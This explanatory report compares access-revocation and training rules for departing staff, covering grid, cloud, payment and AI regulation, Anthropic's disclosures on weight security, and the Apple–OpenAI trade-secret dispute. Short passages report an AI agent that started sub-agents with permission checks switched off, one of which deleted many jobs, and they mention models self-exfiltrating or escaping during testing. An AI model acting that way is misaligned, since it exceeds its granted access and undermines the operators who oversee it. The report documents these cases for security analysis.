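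The catalogue has stricter requirements for signatures. Under PS-6, people must sign an access agreement before they get access, and sign again when the agreement changes or at an interval the organisation chooses. PL-4, which covers rules of behaviour, is closest to what most companies mean by a policy acknowledgment. Before granting access, the organisation must have a documented statement from each person that they have read the rules, understand them and agree to follow them. Two optional additions require people to sign an acknowledgment of their post-employment duties, one on joining and the other on leaving. FedRAMP includes neither in its baselines, so a cloud company can pass without asking leavers to sign anything.

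### FedRAMP withdraws its hours

FedRAMP approves cloud services for use by US federal agencies, and an AI company that sells a hosted model to the government may need its approval. The programme used to set the values that NIST leaves blank. *PS-4 Personnel Termination (L)(M)(H)*, a copy of the old values from the compliance firm Cloudaware, gives four hours to disable a leaver's access at the Moderate level. myctrl.tools' *PS-4 Personnel Termination* gives one hour, in a listing for military cloud services. The two sites list different limits for FedRAMP's High level. For transfers, Cloudaware's *PS-5 Personnel Transfer (L)(M)(H)* gives 24 hours to begin the changes.

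Both sites still display these figures, but FedRAMP is dropping them. In June 2026, FedRAMP's *Initial Outcome of Rev5 Baseline RFCs (RFC-0026 through RFC-0030)* (2026) announced the removal of the vast majority of assigned values. Providers must now document their own periods, based on their practice, for FedRAMP and its client agencies to review. The current official text of PS-4 has no FedRAMP value.

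FedRAMP's certification rules have allowed providers to adopt the new system since 4 July 2026 and require them to do so from 1 January 2027. Providers already approved have until their first independent assessment completed after that date. In December 2026, one approved provider may therefore still be working to a four-hour limit while another works to a time limit it chose itself.

FedRAMP is also replacing the whole scheme. In the new scheme's entry on accounts, in *Identity and Access Management* (2026), FedRAMP asks providers to manage the life cycle of all accounts, roles and groups securely through automation, but the entry sets no deadline in hours. Existing approvals under the old scheme end on 31 December 2028, according to *Time for a Change*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

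### The 24-hour rule for the power grid

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes binding standards for the power grid, sets the most detailed deadlines. In the United States, its standards need approval from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). NERC's *CIP-004-7* covers staff who have access to control systems that NERC classes as having a high or medium impact on the grid.

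Within 24 hours of a termination, the company must remove the person's ability to enter secure areas unescorted and to log in remotely. It must cut off their access to sensitive information about the systems by the end of the next calendar day. Within 30 days, it must also revoke the person's individual accounts and change any shared passwords they knew, but only for high-impact systems.

NERC's *Technical Rationale and Justification for Reliability Standard CIP-004-7* (2020) explains that the first two removals should prevent any further access, so accounts on individual devices can wait thirty days. Someone who can't get through the gate or onto the network can't reach a substation computer, even with a valid password for it. The same reasoning would cover an old SSH key to a training machine that engineers can reach only through the company network, but not an API key to a cloud service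 that accepts requests from anywhere on the internet.

For transfers, the deadline instead depends on when the company *determines* that the person no longer needs the access. The company must revoke it by the end of the next day, so a manager who delays the decision also delays the deadline. NERC partly makes up for this by requiring the company to check every quarter that each person with access has a record authorising it, and at least every 15 months that every account's privileges are still necessary.

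Under CIP-004-7, staff must complete security training before they get access, except in defined emergencies, and repeat it at least every 15 months. The company also checks their identity and seven years of criminal history. The training must cover the security policies, but the standard does not require anyone to sign them. The company also has to remind staff of good practice every quarter, and posters are enough. According to NERC's rationale, the company need not show that each person received or understood these reminders.

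These deadlines will stay in force for some time. In March 2026 FERC approved eleven revised grid security standards, mainly to accommodate virtual machines. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026) gives their effective date as 1 April 2028. The personnel standard is among those affected, according to Morgan Lewis' *Virtualization in the CIP Environment* (2026).

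### Payment cards, ISO certificates and health records

PCI DSS, the payment card industry's security standard, binds companies that handle card data, usually through their contracts with banks. It requires them to revoke a terminated user's access immediately. This appears stricter than a 24-hour deadline but is less precise, because an assessor has to decide whether Monday morning counts as "immediately" after a Friday evening departure. Staff must take security training when they join and at least once every 12 months, and must acknowledge each year that they have read and understood the security policy. An AI company that takes card payments may be covered, but only for systems that handle card data or could affect its security, which would not normally include a model-training cluster.

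ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security, and outside auditors certify organisations against it. Its controls include removing access rights in line with the organisation's own policy, telling departing staff which duties continue after they leave, and having staff acknowledge the security policies. ISO 42001, published in 2023, is the equivalent for managing AI, and requires relevant staff to be competent and to know the organisation's AI policy. Neither standard sets a deadline for revoking access. A certificate is evidence that an organisation has a process for removing access, but customers have to ask for the policy to find out how fast the process is.

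The strictest deadline is in a rule that the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) proposed in January 2025 and that has not taken effect. It would give organisations holding electronic health records one hour to end a worker's access after the job ends. The existing rule calls for procedures to end access but sets no deadline. Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) reports that HHS has moved the projected final date from May 2026 to July 2027 and reclassified the work as "long term actions".

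The health sector has resisted the whole proposal, which covers far more than offboarding. It drew nearly 5,000 comments, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Feds push back HIPAA security rule overhaul to July 2027*. In December 2025, an association of health IT executives and more than 100 health systems and other provider organisations asked HHS to withdraw it. In their letter, quoted by HIPAA Journal, they complained of an "extreme and unnecessary regulatory burden". Davis Wright Tremaine expects HHS to finalise only some of the proposals, probably the less controversial ones. The one-hour limit may or may not be among them, and it is not a current requirement.

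### Rules written for AI

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers of the most advanced models to write, publish and follow a safety framework. Their texts are substantially identical, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. The framework must cover catastrophic risks from the developer's internal use of its models. SB 53 also requires the framework to describe how the developer protects unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer by people inside or outside the company.

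The developer decides what that protection includes. According to the same guide, neither law sets a minimum standard for the plan, so a developer could promise to close accounts within an hour, within a week, or with no stated deadline. But the law requires a developer to follow its own framework, and one that publishes a one-hour limit and then misses it has failed to do so.

SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models set deadlines for reporting incidents after they occur. SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU code allows between 2 and 15 days, depending on severity.

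The EU code is more specific about insiders than the two state laws. Signing it is voluntary, although developers that don't sign still have to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Signatories agree to protect against insider threats, which in the code include models that try to copy themselves out or commit sabotage. The measures it names include training in how to recognise insider threats and background checks on people who could reach unreleased weights. Signatories must also describe all the security measures they have in place to the European AI Office. A regulator could therefore ask about offboarding, but the code sets no deadline for revoking access.

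The AI Act itself deals with staff mainly as users of AI. As adopted in 2024, it requires companies that supply or use AI systems to ensure, as far as they can, that their staff have enough AI literacy, which means the skills and knowledge to use AI in an informed way and recognise its risks. An organisation that uses a high-risk system, for example to screen job applicants, must have it overseen by people with the necessary competence, training and authority. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed shifting the literacy duty from companies to governments and itself, and postponing the high-risk rules.

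Neither the literacy duty nor the oversight duty is really about security. A company could run an excellent literacy course without mentioning API keys. The oversight duty does affect access, because someone who can override a high-risk system presumably should lose that power when they move to another job. The Act sets no deadline for removing it.

ETSI, a European standards body, has published a baseline security standard for AI, EN 304 223. It calls for AI security training suited to each person's role and for access controls on models, data and training pipelines, but it sets no deadline for revoking access. In the US, NIST began work in 2025 on "overlays", which adapt SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls, to particular uses of AI. An overlay can specify values that the catalogue leaves open, so it would be a natural place for NIST to recommend a revocation deadline for people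 who can reach model weights.

### The rules compared

| Rule | Who is bound | Deadline for revocation | Duty to train or sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST SP 800-53 | US federal agencies; others by contract or choice | Organisation chooses | Signed access agreement and rules of behaviour before access |
| FedRAMP | Cloud services for US federal agencies | One or four hours under the old values; provider chooses under the 2026 rules | Signed access agreement before access |
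| NERC CIP-004-7 | Companies running high- and medium-impact grid systems | 24 hours for remote and unescorted physical access; 30 days for individual accounts and shared passwords on high-impact systems | Training before access and every 15 months; no signature |
| PCI DSS | Companies that handle card data | Immediately | Training on joining and yearly; yearly acknowledgment |
| ISO 27001 | Organisations that want the certificate | Organisation chooses | Security training; staff acknowledge policies |
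| ISO 42001 | Organisations that want the certificate | None | Competence and awareness of the AI policy |
| US health-data proposal | Health providers, insurers and their suppliers | One hour; not in force | Security training |
| EU AI Act (2024 text) | Suppliers and users of AI systems | None | AI literacy; trained overseers for high-risk systems |
| EU code of practice | Developers that sign it | None | Training on insider threats |
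| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Developers of the most advanced models | None; developer must follow its own framework | None on security |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Voluntary | None | AI security training by role |

Only NERC has a deadline in hours that is fully in force. FedRAMP's old deadlines still apply to providers that haven't yet moved to the new rules, and PCI DSS sets a deadline but doesn't state it in hours or days. Every rule written for AI leaves the timing of revocation to the company.

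### Why the deadlines differ

The usual argument for revoking access quickly is that an angry leaver may do harm. In its rationale, NERC stresses prompt revocation for people who leave or change jobs against their will, since they may react in a hostile or destructive way. According to NERC, FERC's earlier order, *Mandatory Reliability Standards for Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2008), directed "immediate" revocation in such cases.

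NERC's drafters considered and rejected an hourly limit. They argued that a company generally can't say to the hour when it terminated someone, and that the fastest practical method is to start removing access when the termination process starts. This argument is convincing for a contractor whose supplier quietly moves them to another client. It is much weaker for dismissals, the cases that worried NERC most, because they often happen in a scheduled meeting.

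Under the guidance that accompanies PS-4, as TAMU-CC reproduces it, an organisation that dismisses someone for cause may consider disabling their accounts before telling them, which goes further than any of the deadlines. The revocation delay can then be zero or negative, provided that HR tells the IT team first and the team knows about every account.

CIP-004-7 aims to prevent compromises that could make the grid unstable, so NERC has the company first remove physical and remote access to the equipment. FedRAMP's old limit dealt with a different kind of harm, data breaches at cloud providers, and did not distinguish between remote logins and other access.

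NERC allows 30 days to change shared passwords for reasons of feasibility. It did not want staff turnover to force companies to change passwords on substation devices constantly. Some devices need a restart or an outage for the change, which many companies may forbid during extreme heat or cold. In that case, the company must document the reason and change the password within 10 days after the conditions end. An AI developer faces a similar problem if changing a service account's key would interrupt a training run that has weeks left. NERC's solution of allowing the delay but requiring a written reason and a new deadline would suit this case fairly well.

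### The evidence behind the numbers

Neither NERC nor FedRAMP justified its figures with data on incidents. In its rationale, NERC cites the danger of a hostile reaction and what companies can manage, but doesn't compare the harm that former staff did within 24 hours with the harm they did later. FedRAMP says its assigned values generally came from older standards that the US defence and homeland security departments had agreed on before they used any commercial cloud services.

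The 24-hour limit reflects a judgement about substations and control rooms. It may still be sensible for a well-run power company, but for an AI developer protecting model weights, the time needed to copy the files is a better starting point. Over a 1-gigabit connection, a departing staff member could copy a one-terabyte model within FedRAMP's old four-hour limit but not within one hour. Copying time is no guide to preventing misuse of an unreleased model, for which a few minutes of access may be enough.

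### Paperwork or proof

The objection to fixed deadlines is that companies work to the deadline and stop thinking about the risk. FedRAMP gave this as a reason for removing the values it had set. It found that almost no provider tried to exceed them in its security plan. If the rule required an action every 30 days, providers planned for that, even when their commercial product might do it daily. FedRAMP published no figures for this, but it has reviewed many of these plans, and the incentive is plausible.

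Training rules can be met even if staff learn nothing. NERC grades a violation by how many people got access without first taking the course, with one person counting as a "lower" violation and four or more as a "severe" one. It does not grade what they learned. Similarly, if auditors check only the central login, a company can appear to have met a deadline for closing accounts while accounts on other systems remain open.

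A numeric deadline lets an auditor count late removals by comparing HR's list of leavers with the dates on which their accounts closed. The auditor can't do this if the rule only says "timely", and the count is open to dispute if it says "immediately". For the 24-hour rule, NERC's examples of good evidence include both a dated sign-off form and logs or some other demonstration that the person no longer has access. Companies must keep their evidence for three years. The quarterly comparison of actual with authorised access can also catch a forgotten account, although it may take three months to do so.

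FedRAMP's new system is meant to keep the audit but drop the common minimum. Each provider states its own period, and assessors check whether the provider meets it. FedRAMP believes this will lead to better security and more accurate documents. It is too early to know, and the system could have the opposite effect, because a provider that sets its own period has a reason to write down 72 hours even if it normally takes two hours.

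SB 53 and the RAISE Act rely on the same idea but leave less to check. A developer's framework need not include a revocation period, and the developer can redact parts of what it publishes. Regulators could still ask in confidence for the period and a list of the credentials it covers. The list may matter more, because revoking every credential a leaver could still use within 24 hours, including any service account key they have seen, would demand far more of most companies than disabling the leaver's login within one hour.

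## What AI developers disclose about their own practice

Laws written for AI let developers set their own deadlines for revoking staff access. Anthropic has published enough for outsiders to examine its staff access in detail, in a safety policy, a 2025 report on its security measures and, since February 2026, periodic risk reports. These documents may not be typical of the industry. Neither the policy nor the security chapter of the 2025 report gives a deadline for closing the accounts of departing staff.

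Google DeepMind said in 2025 that, as a general principle, only people who need access should have it, and only for as long as they need it. It also described a team that continuously reviews access. Such a team could catch permissions people kept from earlier jobs in the company. How many it catches depends on how often it reviews each permission and whether its records include every permission.

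### How staff reach Anthropic's weights

In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), with more than 100 new security controls. An employee who needs access to model weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get approval from a second person at the time of the request. Anthropic says the permission expires automatically after a limited period.

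This is a form of just-in-time access. It should help when offboarding is slow, because someone who had left but whose login still worked would need a colleague to approve a new request. But Anthropic doesn't say how long a permission lasts, how many people can ask for one or how often approvers refuse.

Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. In 2025 it called these limits preliminary and said it expected them eventually to make it very difficult to copy a model out before anyone noticed. It published neither the limits nor the size of its models, so outsiders can't calculate how long copying a model would take. Its plans for improvement included "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls". The number of exceptions matters because an employee with a permanent exception to the approval rule has standing access.

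Anthropic's August 2026 risk report lists ten controls on model weights, according to the security blog ai.rud.is (*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). One requires privileged cloud users to authenticate again every hour. If that check goes through the central login, a departing staff member's cloud session would end within an hour of their login being disabled, compared with up to 12 hours in the AWS example. Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten controls without identifying the six, so readers can't tell whether the hourly check is one of them.

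Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends that once AI can replace a company's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress, a developer should be able to argue convincingly that even a malicious insider with the highest level of access would get little help in causing a catastrophe. The controls would have to apply to everyone, including the chief executive. Anthropic describes this as a recommendation for the whole industry that it can't commit to following alone. Anthropic itself plans to log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for worrying behaviour by staff and AI systems.

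The August report describes an incident in which an employee, whose AI use Anthropic did not log, gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Staff learned of the agents from the deletion, according to ai.rud.is, and monitoring still does not cover every employee or all use of sensitive clusters. The logs might also fail to show a former employee's key being used in an unmonitored area.

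### Which insiders the ASL-3 standard covers

Anthropic's ASL-3 is meant to protect model weights against most attackers, including criminal groups, corporate espionage teams and some insiders. Under the version of the policy in force when ASL-3 began, Anthropic promised robust controls against "basic" insiders, who had no access to systems that process model weights. It put "sophisticated" insiders, who had such access permanently or could request it for a limited time, out of scope.

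The term "sophisticated insider" is misleading because its definition doesn't depend on skill. If the definition includes former staff, it covers anyone who has left but can still log in to a system that processes weights. In that case, Anthropic's commitment under the standard to stop them would apply only once it had revoked that access. The two-person approval rule applies mainly to sophisticated insiders, so it may make theft harder for them even though Anthropic doesn't claim to be able to stop them.

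Anthropic made this exclusion on 14 May 2025, the same month it activated ASL-3. Until then it had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic explained in the policy's changelog that the main danger at this level was large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and that a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably defeats the safeguards, was more likely to cause this than theft. It added that the relatively few employees who could steal a model did not significantly affect the risk. This is a fair point about the number of potential thieves, but it understates the harm one could do, because a single employee who posted the weights online would give large numbers of people a model without safeguards.

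### The dispute over cloud partners' staff

*Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (November 2025), by Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argues that Anthropic was probably breaking its own policy, which promises to protect model weights against corporate espionage teams. Amazon and Google run Claude for their customers, and Microsoft had just announced that it would too, so copies of the weights sit in many data centres that Anthropic does not own. Habryka argued that if a senior executive at one of these companies ordered a theft, its staff could alter the access logs and spend as long as they liked with a machine that had the weights in memory, and that a competent team could then extract them. Anthropic had published a paper on how to protect data on such machines, but Habryka believed that most data centres did not yet follow its recommendations.

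Habryka thought a theft was unlikely, and estimated about a 6% chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. Habryka objected because the policy promised protection against a class of attackers, whether or not they were motivated to attack.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in all its cloud environments and had made no exceptions, but said he could not discuss particular partnerships. According to Habryka, Clinton later added that the exclusion of sophisticated insiders dealt with the objection. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, agreed that the scenario was out of scope, because "insider" could naturally mean anyone with authorised access, whoever employed them. Habryka estimated that this would exempt 2,000 to 3,000 people, while readers of the policy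 had assumed 50 to 100.

Karnofsky then narrowed the claim, writing that he had been thinking of people with authorised access to the weights themselves and did not know why the policy referred to systems that process weights. On this reading, Anthropic has promised to stop a data-centre technician who has physical access to the machine but no permission to use the weights, and Karnofsky's impression was that it could.

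Habryka has the stronger argument about the meaning of "insider", because the policy tied its definitions of insider risk to "internal employees", which most people would take to mean Anthropic's own staff. It is less clear whether the theft would work. Another reply cited AWS's Nitro hardware, which is designed so that no AWS employee can read a customer's data, and a review by the security firm NCC Group that found no gaps undermining that claim. Habryka countered that people with unlimited access to hardware have a long history of breaking such protections. The review is good evidence that the hardware would stop an ordinary administrator, but weaker evidence that it would stop a team left alone with the machine. Neither side produced a test of Anthropic's actual setup.

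The dispute shows that Anthropic can't control all access to its weights by closing its own accounts, because cloud providers offboard their own staff. According to Anthropic's 2025 report, partners must have equivalent controls, including protection against insider threats and approval of access to deployed models, but the report gives no deadline for ending the access of staff who leave a partner. If a partner takes a month to close a former employee's access to machines that run Claude, that person keeps the access for a month, however quickly Anthropic offboards its own staff.

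Karnofsky had said he would push for clearer wording in the next version, but in February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the whole policy instead. It now regards lists of required controls as too rigid for future models and prefers to ask what argument a developer could make about its risks. Version 3.4, from July 2026, mentions employees, contractors and "other insiders" but does not define the term. According to ai.rud.is, the August risk report still puts sophisticated insiders outside ASL-3's scope and adds that no leading AI developer, including Anthropic, can reliably stop such insiders or the most capable state attackers.

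### Outside testers and contractors

Developers also give access to people they don't employ. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a Google-supported study by the UK defence think tank RUSI, covers one such group, the outside organisations that test models. The study drew on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts in all. It found no shared international standard for such access and described current decisions as ad hoc. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber scheme vets security researchers before letting them use more permissive models, but it covers only cybersecurity.

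One risk RUSI identifies is "access persistence" (also called residual access), in which a tester's access stays active after the agreed period and someone exploits it. The experts rated the risk high for testers who can modify a model's internals, work with its connected tools or reach the computers it runs on, and medium for those who can only send it questions. RUSI marks the risk as not applicable for testers who can read the weights, which is hard to understand, because a tester who can still read the weights a month after the contract ends could copy them.

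RUSI proposes that developers make testers' credentials expire automatically. Developers and testers would share responsibility for regular checks on access, termination checklists, offboarding procedures, contracts with end dates and a search for dormant accounts. Automatic expiry is probably the most useful of these measures, because it works even if nobody tells the developer that a tester has changed jobs. Shared responsibility is riskier, since each side may assume the other has closed the account. RUSI doesn't suggest how soon access should end when a tester leaves partway through a project.

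The ratings are expert judgements, which Hurel and colleagues call indicative, and the evidence for this risk is thin. Their only example is a folder that a company working for Anthropic left open on the internet. They acknowledge that this was a configuration mistake, and no evidence emerged that anyone had misused the contents. The example does not involve a tester who kept access after a contract ended.

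Contractors who rate a model's answers are a much larger group. About 50,000 people had access to Anthropic's models through its human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Anthropic left the vetting to outside vendors and admitted that many screened too weakly to stop even the less capable kind of biological attacker it plans for. During those eleven months, the platforms ran without the filters meant to block help with biological weapons and without logging what those filters would have caught. Contractors also misused an API key on the platforms to reach Mythos Preview. With so many contractors joining and leaving, Anthropic presumably depends on each vendor to report departures.

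The February 2026 risk report did not cover these platforms because Anthropic had not considered them a source of risk. In August, Anthropic lowered its assessment of how safe it had been earlier and concluded that other, similar problems were now more likely to exist. This admission is candid, but it also shows a limit of voluntary disclosure. A company can report only the gaps it has found, so its risk report will also omit any account missing from its offboarding list.

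### What a certificate tests

Anthropic holds security certificates and audit reports, including SOC 2 Type 2, ISO 27001 and ISO 42001. Companies often offer such documents to customers who ask about staff offboarding.

In a SOC 2 report, an independent accountant assesses a company's controls against criteria from the US accounting profession. The criteria include removing access when people no longer need it. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over a period, typically several months to a year. To test offboarding, the auditor usually samples people who have left and compares each person's last day with the date their account closed.

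An audit sample can easily miss a few failures. Suppose 200 people leave a company in a year and it misses its own deadline for removing access for 10 of them. If the auditor picks 25 leavers at random, there is about a one in four chance that the sample includes none of the 10. If it does include one, the auditor records an exception but may still conclude that the controls worked well enough overall. Companies are also tested against their own deadlines, so one that allows a week can pass more easily than one that allows an hour. Companies normally share the full report only with customers who agree to keep it confidential.

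ISO 27001 and ISO 42001 certificates reveal less about individual cases because they mainly show that a company has a process. A certificate may cover the whole company or only the service it sells. A customer who wants to know about access to model weights would need to check that the certificate covers the research clusters, then ask which credentials the auditor traced.

### Three figures that would answer the question

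Outsiders could judge a developer's offboarding far better if the developer published its typical and longest revocation delays, the share of revocations that missed the deadline, and the share of staff who had completed security training. Anthropic's policy and the security chapter of its 2025 report contain none of these figures. The chapter does report that 5.2% of employees worked on security or closely related jobs, just above the 5% minimum Anthropic had anticipated. This figure measures effort and is little help in judging how quickly accounts close.

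The figures would need careful definitions. The share of late revocations is

*late share = departures with any credential still working after the deadline ÷ all departures*

Suppose 400 employees and 100 contractors leave a company in a year, and 20 of the employees and 30 of the contractors keep some access past the deadline. The late share is 50 out of 500, or 10%. If the company counts only people in its HR system, and that system leaves out contractors, it would report 5%, even though its employee figures are accurate. Transfers between teams would need a separate count.

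Training completion is the easiest of the three to collect because the training system already records it. It is also the least informative, because even a 99% completion rate does not show whether anyone behaves differently afterwards.

### Confidentiality and reporting

Developers have good reasons to keep some of this private. A list of systems that are slow to cut off leavers would show a disgruntled employee which ones they could still use after leaving. Anthropic left the specific weaknesses of its monitoring out of the public risk report to keep them out of search engines and AI training data, and Clinton would not describe the protections at individual cloud partners. The policy allows redactions for reasons including public safety and trade secrets, but requires Anthropic to disclose that each one exists and to try to justify it briefly.

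The security argument against disclosure is much weaker for overall figures. If a company announces that it closed 95% of accounts within 24 hours, an attacker learns almost nothing about which accounts are in the other 5%. Insiders may already know the weaknesses. In July 2026, Anthropic stopped sending its complete risk report to all staff with regular clearance, partly because the company had grown, but it still shares the report with at least 200 employees. Redacting the public version hides the details from outside hackers and former employees, but not from current staff who have read the full report.

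Developers could give regulators the details in confidence, as *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* recommends for insider threats generally. Regulators could then compare companies, insist on common definitions and ask for evidence, which readers of a redacted report cannot do. In a 2026 letter about AI models escaping during testing, US Rep. Casar's office similarly complained that Anthropic had not fully answered the question of which internal systems a compromised model could reach. A regulator's files could become a target, since they would describe the weak points of every major developer in one place. Sending totals by default, and details only on request, would reduce that risk.

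Private scrutiny by outsiders can find problems. An employee of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. Anthropic's policy also provides for outside reviewers to read the risk report with almost nothing redacted and publish their opinion, including on whether the redactions were reasonable. The policy requires this review only when a heavily redacted report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can request a review at other times. The Next Web reported that the trust had not done so as of mid-August 2026.

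## Incidents and court cases in which insiders misused access

Companies publish little about how well they close leavers' accounts, but a lawsuit or a criminal charge can contain a detailed account of a single departure. In most of the cases below, the harm would still have happened if the employer had ended all of the person's access at the close of their last day. A jury has convicted one of the people involved, the former Google engineer Linwei Ding. Much of the rest is allegation, often from a company with money at stake.

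### Apple's case against Chang Liu

Chang Liu, a senior electrical engineer at Apple for eight years, left for OpenAI in January 2026. In July, Apple sued Liu, OpenAI, its hardware subsidiary io Products, and OpenAI's chief hardware officer, Tang Tan, who had spent 24 years at Apple. Apple brought four claims under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act and two for breach of contract, according to JURIST's *Apple challenges OpenAI's hardware push in trade-secret lawsuit*. The suit concerns product designs, manufacturing methods and suppliers, not model weights.

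In its complaint, as described in *Stolen laptops, data breaches, secret moles, and recruiting-as-espionage* (Forlini, 2026), Apple says Liu kept at least one work laptop, did not respond to requests for an exit interview and never confirmed that he had returned all his devices. He then allegedly discovered that an authentication bug still let him access Apple's network storage from the laptop. Apple calls the bug rare and previously unknown. The complaint quotes a message in which Liu told a friend at Apple that he could still get in and called this "so funny".

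Apple alleges that Liu then downloaded dozens of confidential files about unreleased products, including a presentation on how it makes and tests a type of circuit board. JURIST reports that one collection was more than 1,000 pages long.

The friend was Yu-Ting "Alyssa" Peng, who still worked at Apple. According to Apple, Liu also got into the corporate network through Peng's work computer, and Peng kept him informed about confidential projects until she joined OpenAI about four months after he did. He allegedly told her which files to take and helped her copy them without alerting the security team. Apple has not sued Peng.

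Most of the allegations against Tan are about recruitment, but two concern offboarding. Apple says Tan obtained a document describing its security procedures for departing staff, and it believes that people he recruited used it to get around those procedures. He also allegedly advised recruits not to say they were going to OpenAI, so that they could stay at Apple as long as possible. If he did, the advice would have prolonged their access, because Apple, according to OpenAI, usually escorts departing staff off the premises immediately.

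Apple has since said it has reason to believe that at least 11 more former employees kept or used its information, according to Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets*. Apple says more than 400 of its former employees now work at OpenAI.

### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI published its answer, *Apple is getting this wrong* (2026), on 3 August, the day Apple asked the court for a preliminary injunction, an order that would apply until the trial. OpenAI argues that Apple employees asked Liu for help after he left, and that Apple commonly fails to close leavers' access. It says former staff can therefore still open Apple files that they don't want and may not know about. OpenAI gave no figures for how often this happens.

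It did publish a long series of messages between Liu and his former colleagues, probably the most detailed public record of a departure from a large technology company. Liu's last day was 22 January. That afternoon a colleague was looking for a drive to copy his files onto. The next morning the colleague was still copying them and planned to finish before going to "click the sad button in workday". Workday is a common HR system, and the button apparently recorded Liu's departure. A little over two hours later, an odd notification made the colleague nervous enough to press the button before the copying was complete.

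If that reading is right, Apple started formal offboarding a day late because a team wanted its files. That day counts as notification time in the total revocation delay, and automating later steps would not have shortened it.

Liu had kept work files in his personal account on iCloud, Apple's online storage service. For more than a week after he left Apple, he let the colleague, who still worked there, stay signed in to the account on a laptop. The colleague signed out at the end of January and told Liu that no copy remained.

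The questions continued in February, when a colleague asked Liu to refresh their memory about a design. In March, Liu told several people which diagram to look for in a team folder and whom to ask about it. Another participant called the exchange "highly irregular" and asked to leave the thread.

These messages support OpenAI's claim that Apple staff went to Liu for help, but they do much less to explain the alleged downloads. Liu could have directed people to the folder from memory, and nobody in the published exchanges asks him to log in to Apple's storage and fetch dozens of files. Apple similarly calls the iCloud material "entirely separate" from its main allegation, according to Claims Journal's *Apple, OpenAI Head to Court in High-Stakes AI Trade Secret Fight* (2026).

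*OpenAI Hits Back at Apple, Slams Company's "Sloppy" Exit Policies* (Qureshi, 2026) describes a September filing in which OpenAI extended the argument. OpenAI contends that Apple encourages engineers to keep work files in personal iCloud accounts, where they mix with family photographs, and then walks departing employees out before they have time to return devices and hand over files. Liu stated that he had opened Apple files after leaving only to help his former co-workers.

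The complaint about escorting people out is fair, since someone who loses access abruptly can't sort out their files afterwards. An employer can avoid this by closing the person's accounts and then arranging a supervised handover. But a hurried exit can explain why someone forgot to return a laptop for a few days, not for months, particularly if Apple is right that Liu ignored its requests.

Apple and OpenAI both say that an authentication fault left Liu with access to Apple's systems. Apple describes the fault as a rare one that he exploited, while OpenAI calls it one example of Apple's careless offboarding. The dispute matters legally because information counts as a trade secret only if its owner took reasonable steps to protect it.

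### What the court has decided so far

Judge Edward Davila has not ruled on whether anyone took trade secrets. On 13 October he ordered the defendants to hand over some evidence early, including material they had used to interview candidates from Apple, and allowed Apple to question Liu, Tan and Peng under oath. He refused a request for all of OpenAI's research on batteries, power management and metal finishes in consumer devices.

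Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Ordered to Respond to Expedited Discovery in Apple Trade Secrets Suit* (2026) summarises that order's account of a disagreement between the two sides' forensic experts. Apple's expert concluded that Liu had used an Apple trade-secret file in March. The expert also concluded that in June Liu had told Peng to have Apple devices "restored", which could mean erasing them. Apple also says Liu used its circuit designs to train an AI model. The defendants' expert found no evidence that Liu had used such a file with any AI platform. Davila declined to choose between the experts but agreed with Apple that logs and other traces might disappear.

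The next day Davila said he was "highly likely" to grant the injunction. OpenAI and the other defendants then agreed not to access, use or disclose Apple's confidential information, and to let Apple's expert inspect copies of devices and accounts that hold it. Davila approved the agreement on 16 October, which made the injunction unnecessary. According to The Dispute Index's *Apple sues OpenAI over trade secrets taken by former employees* (2026), the agreement does not decide whether the defendants took any secrets. Davila's remark at the hearing was not a finding, though it suggests that he took Apple's case seriously.

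His latest order set the trial for 19 July 2027 (Sellers, 2026, *A trial date is set in Apple and OpenAI's ongoing legal battle*). On 27 November OpenAI countersued and withdrew its request to dismiss the case, without giving a reason.

| Date | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 22 January 2026 | Liu's last day at Apple | OpenAI |
| 23 January | Colleague goes to press the Workday button | Messages published by OpenAI |
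| End of January | Colleague signs out of Liu's iCloud account | Messages published by OpenAI |
| After departure | Liu downloads dozens of files through the bug | Apple's allegation |
| March | Liu uses an Apple trade-secret file | Apple's expert |
| 10 July | Apple sues | Court record |
| 16 October | Judge approves agreement on Apple's information | Court record |
| 27 November | OpenAI countersues | Court record |
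| 19 July 2027 | Trial due to start | Court record |

### Whether prompt offboarding would have stopped Liu

Ordinary offboarding would most clearly have dealt with the laptop. If Apple had recovered it on 22 January, Liu could not have used it to reach the network storage, whatever was wrong with the authentication system. Apple might also have locked or erased it remotely, since it must have been online to download files from Apple's network.

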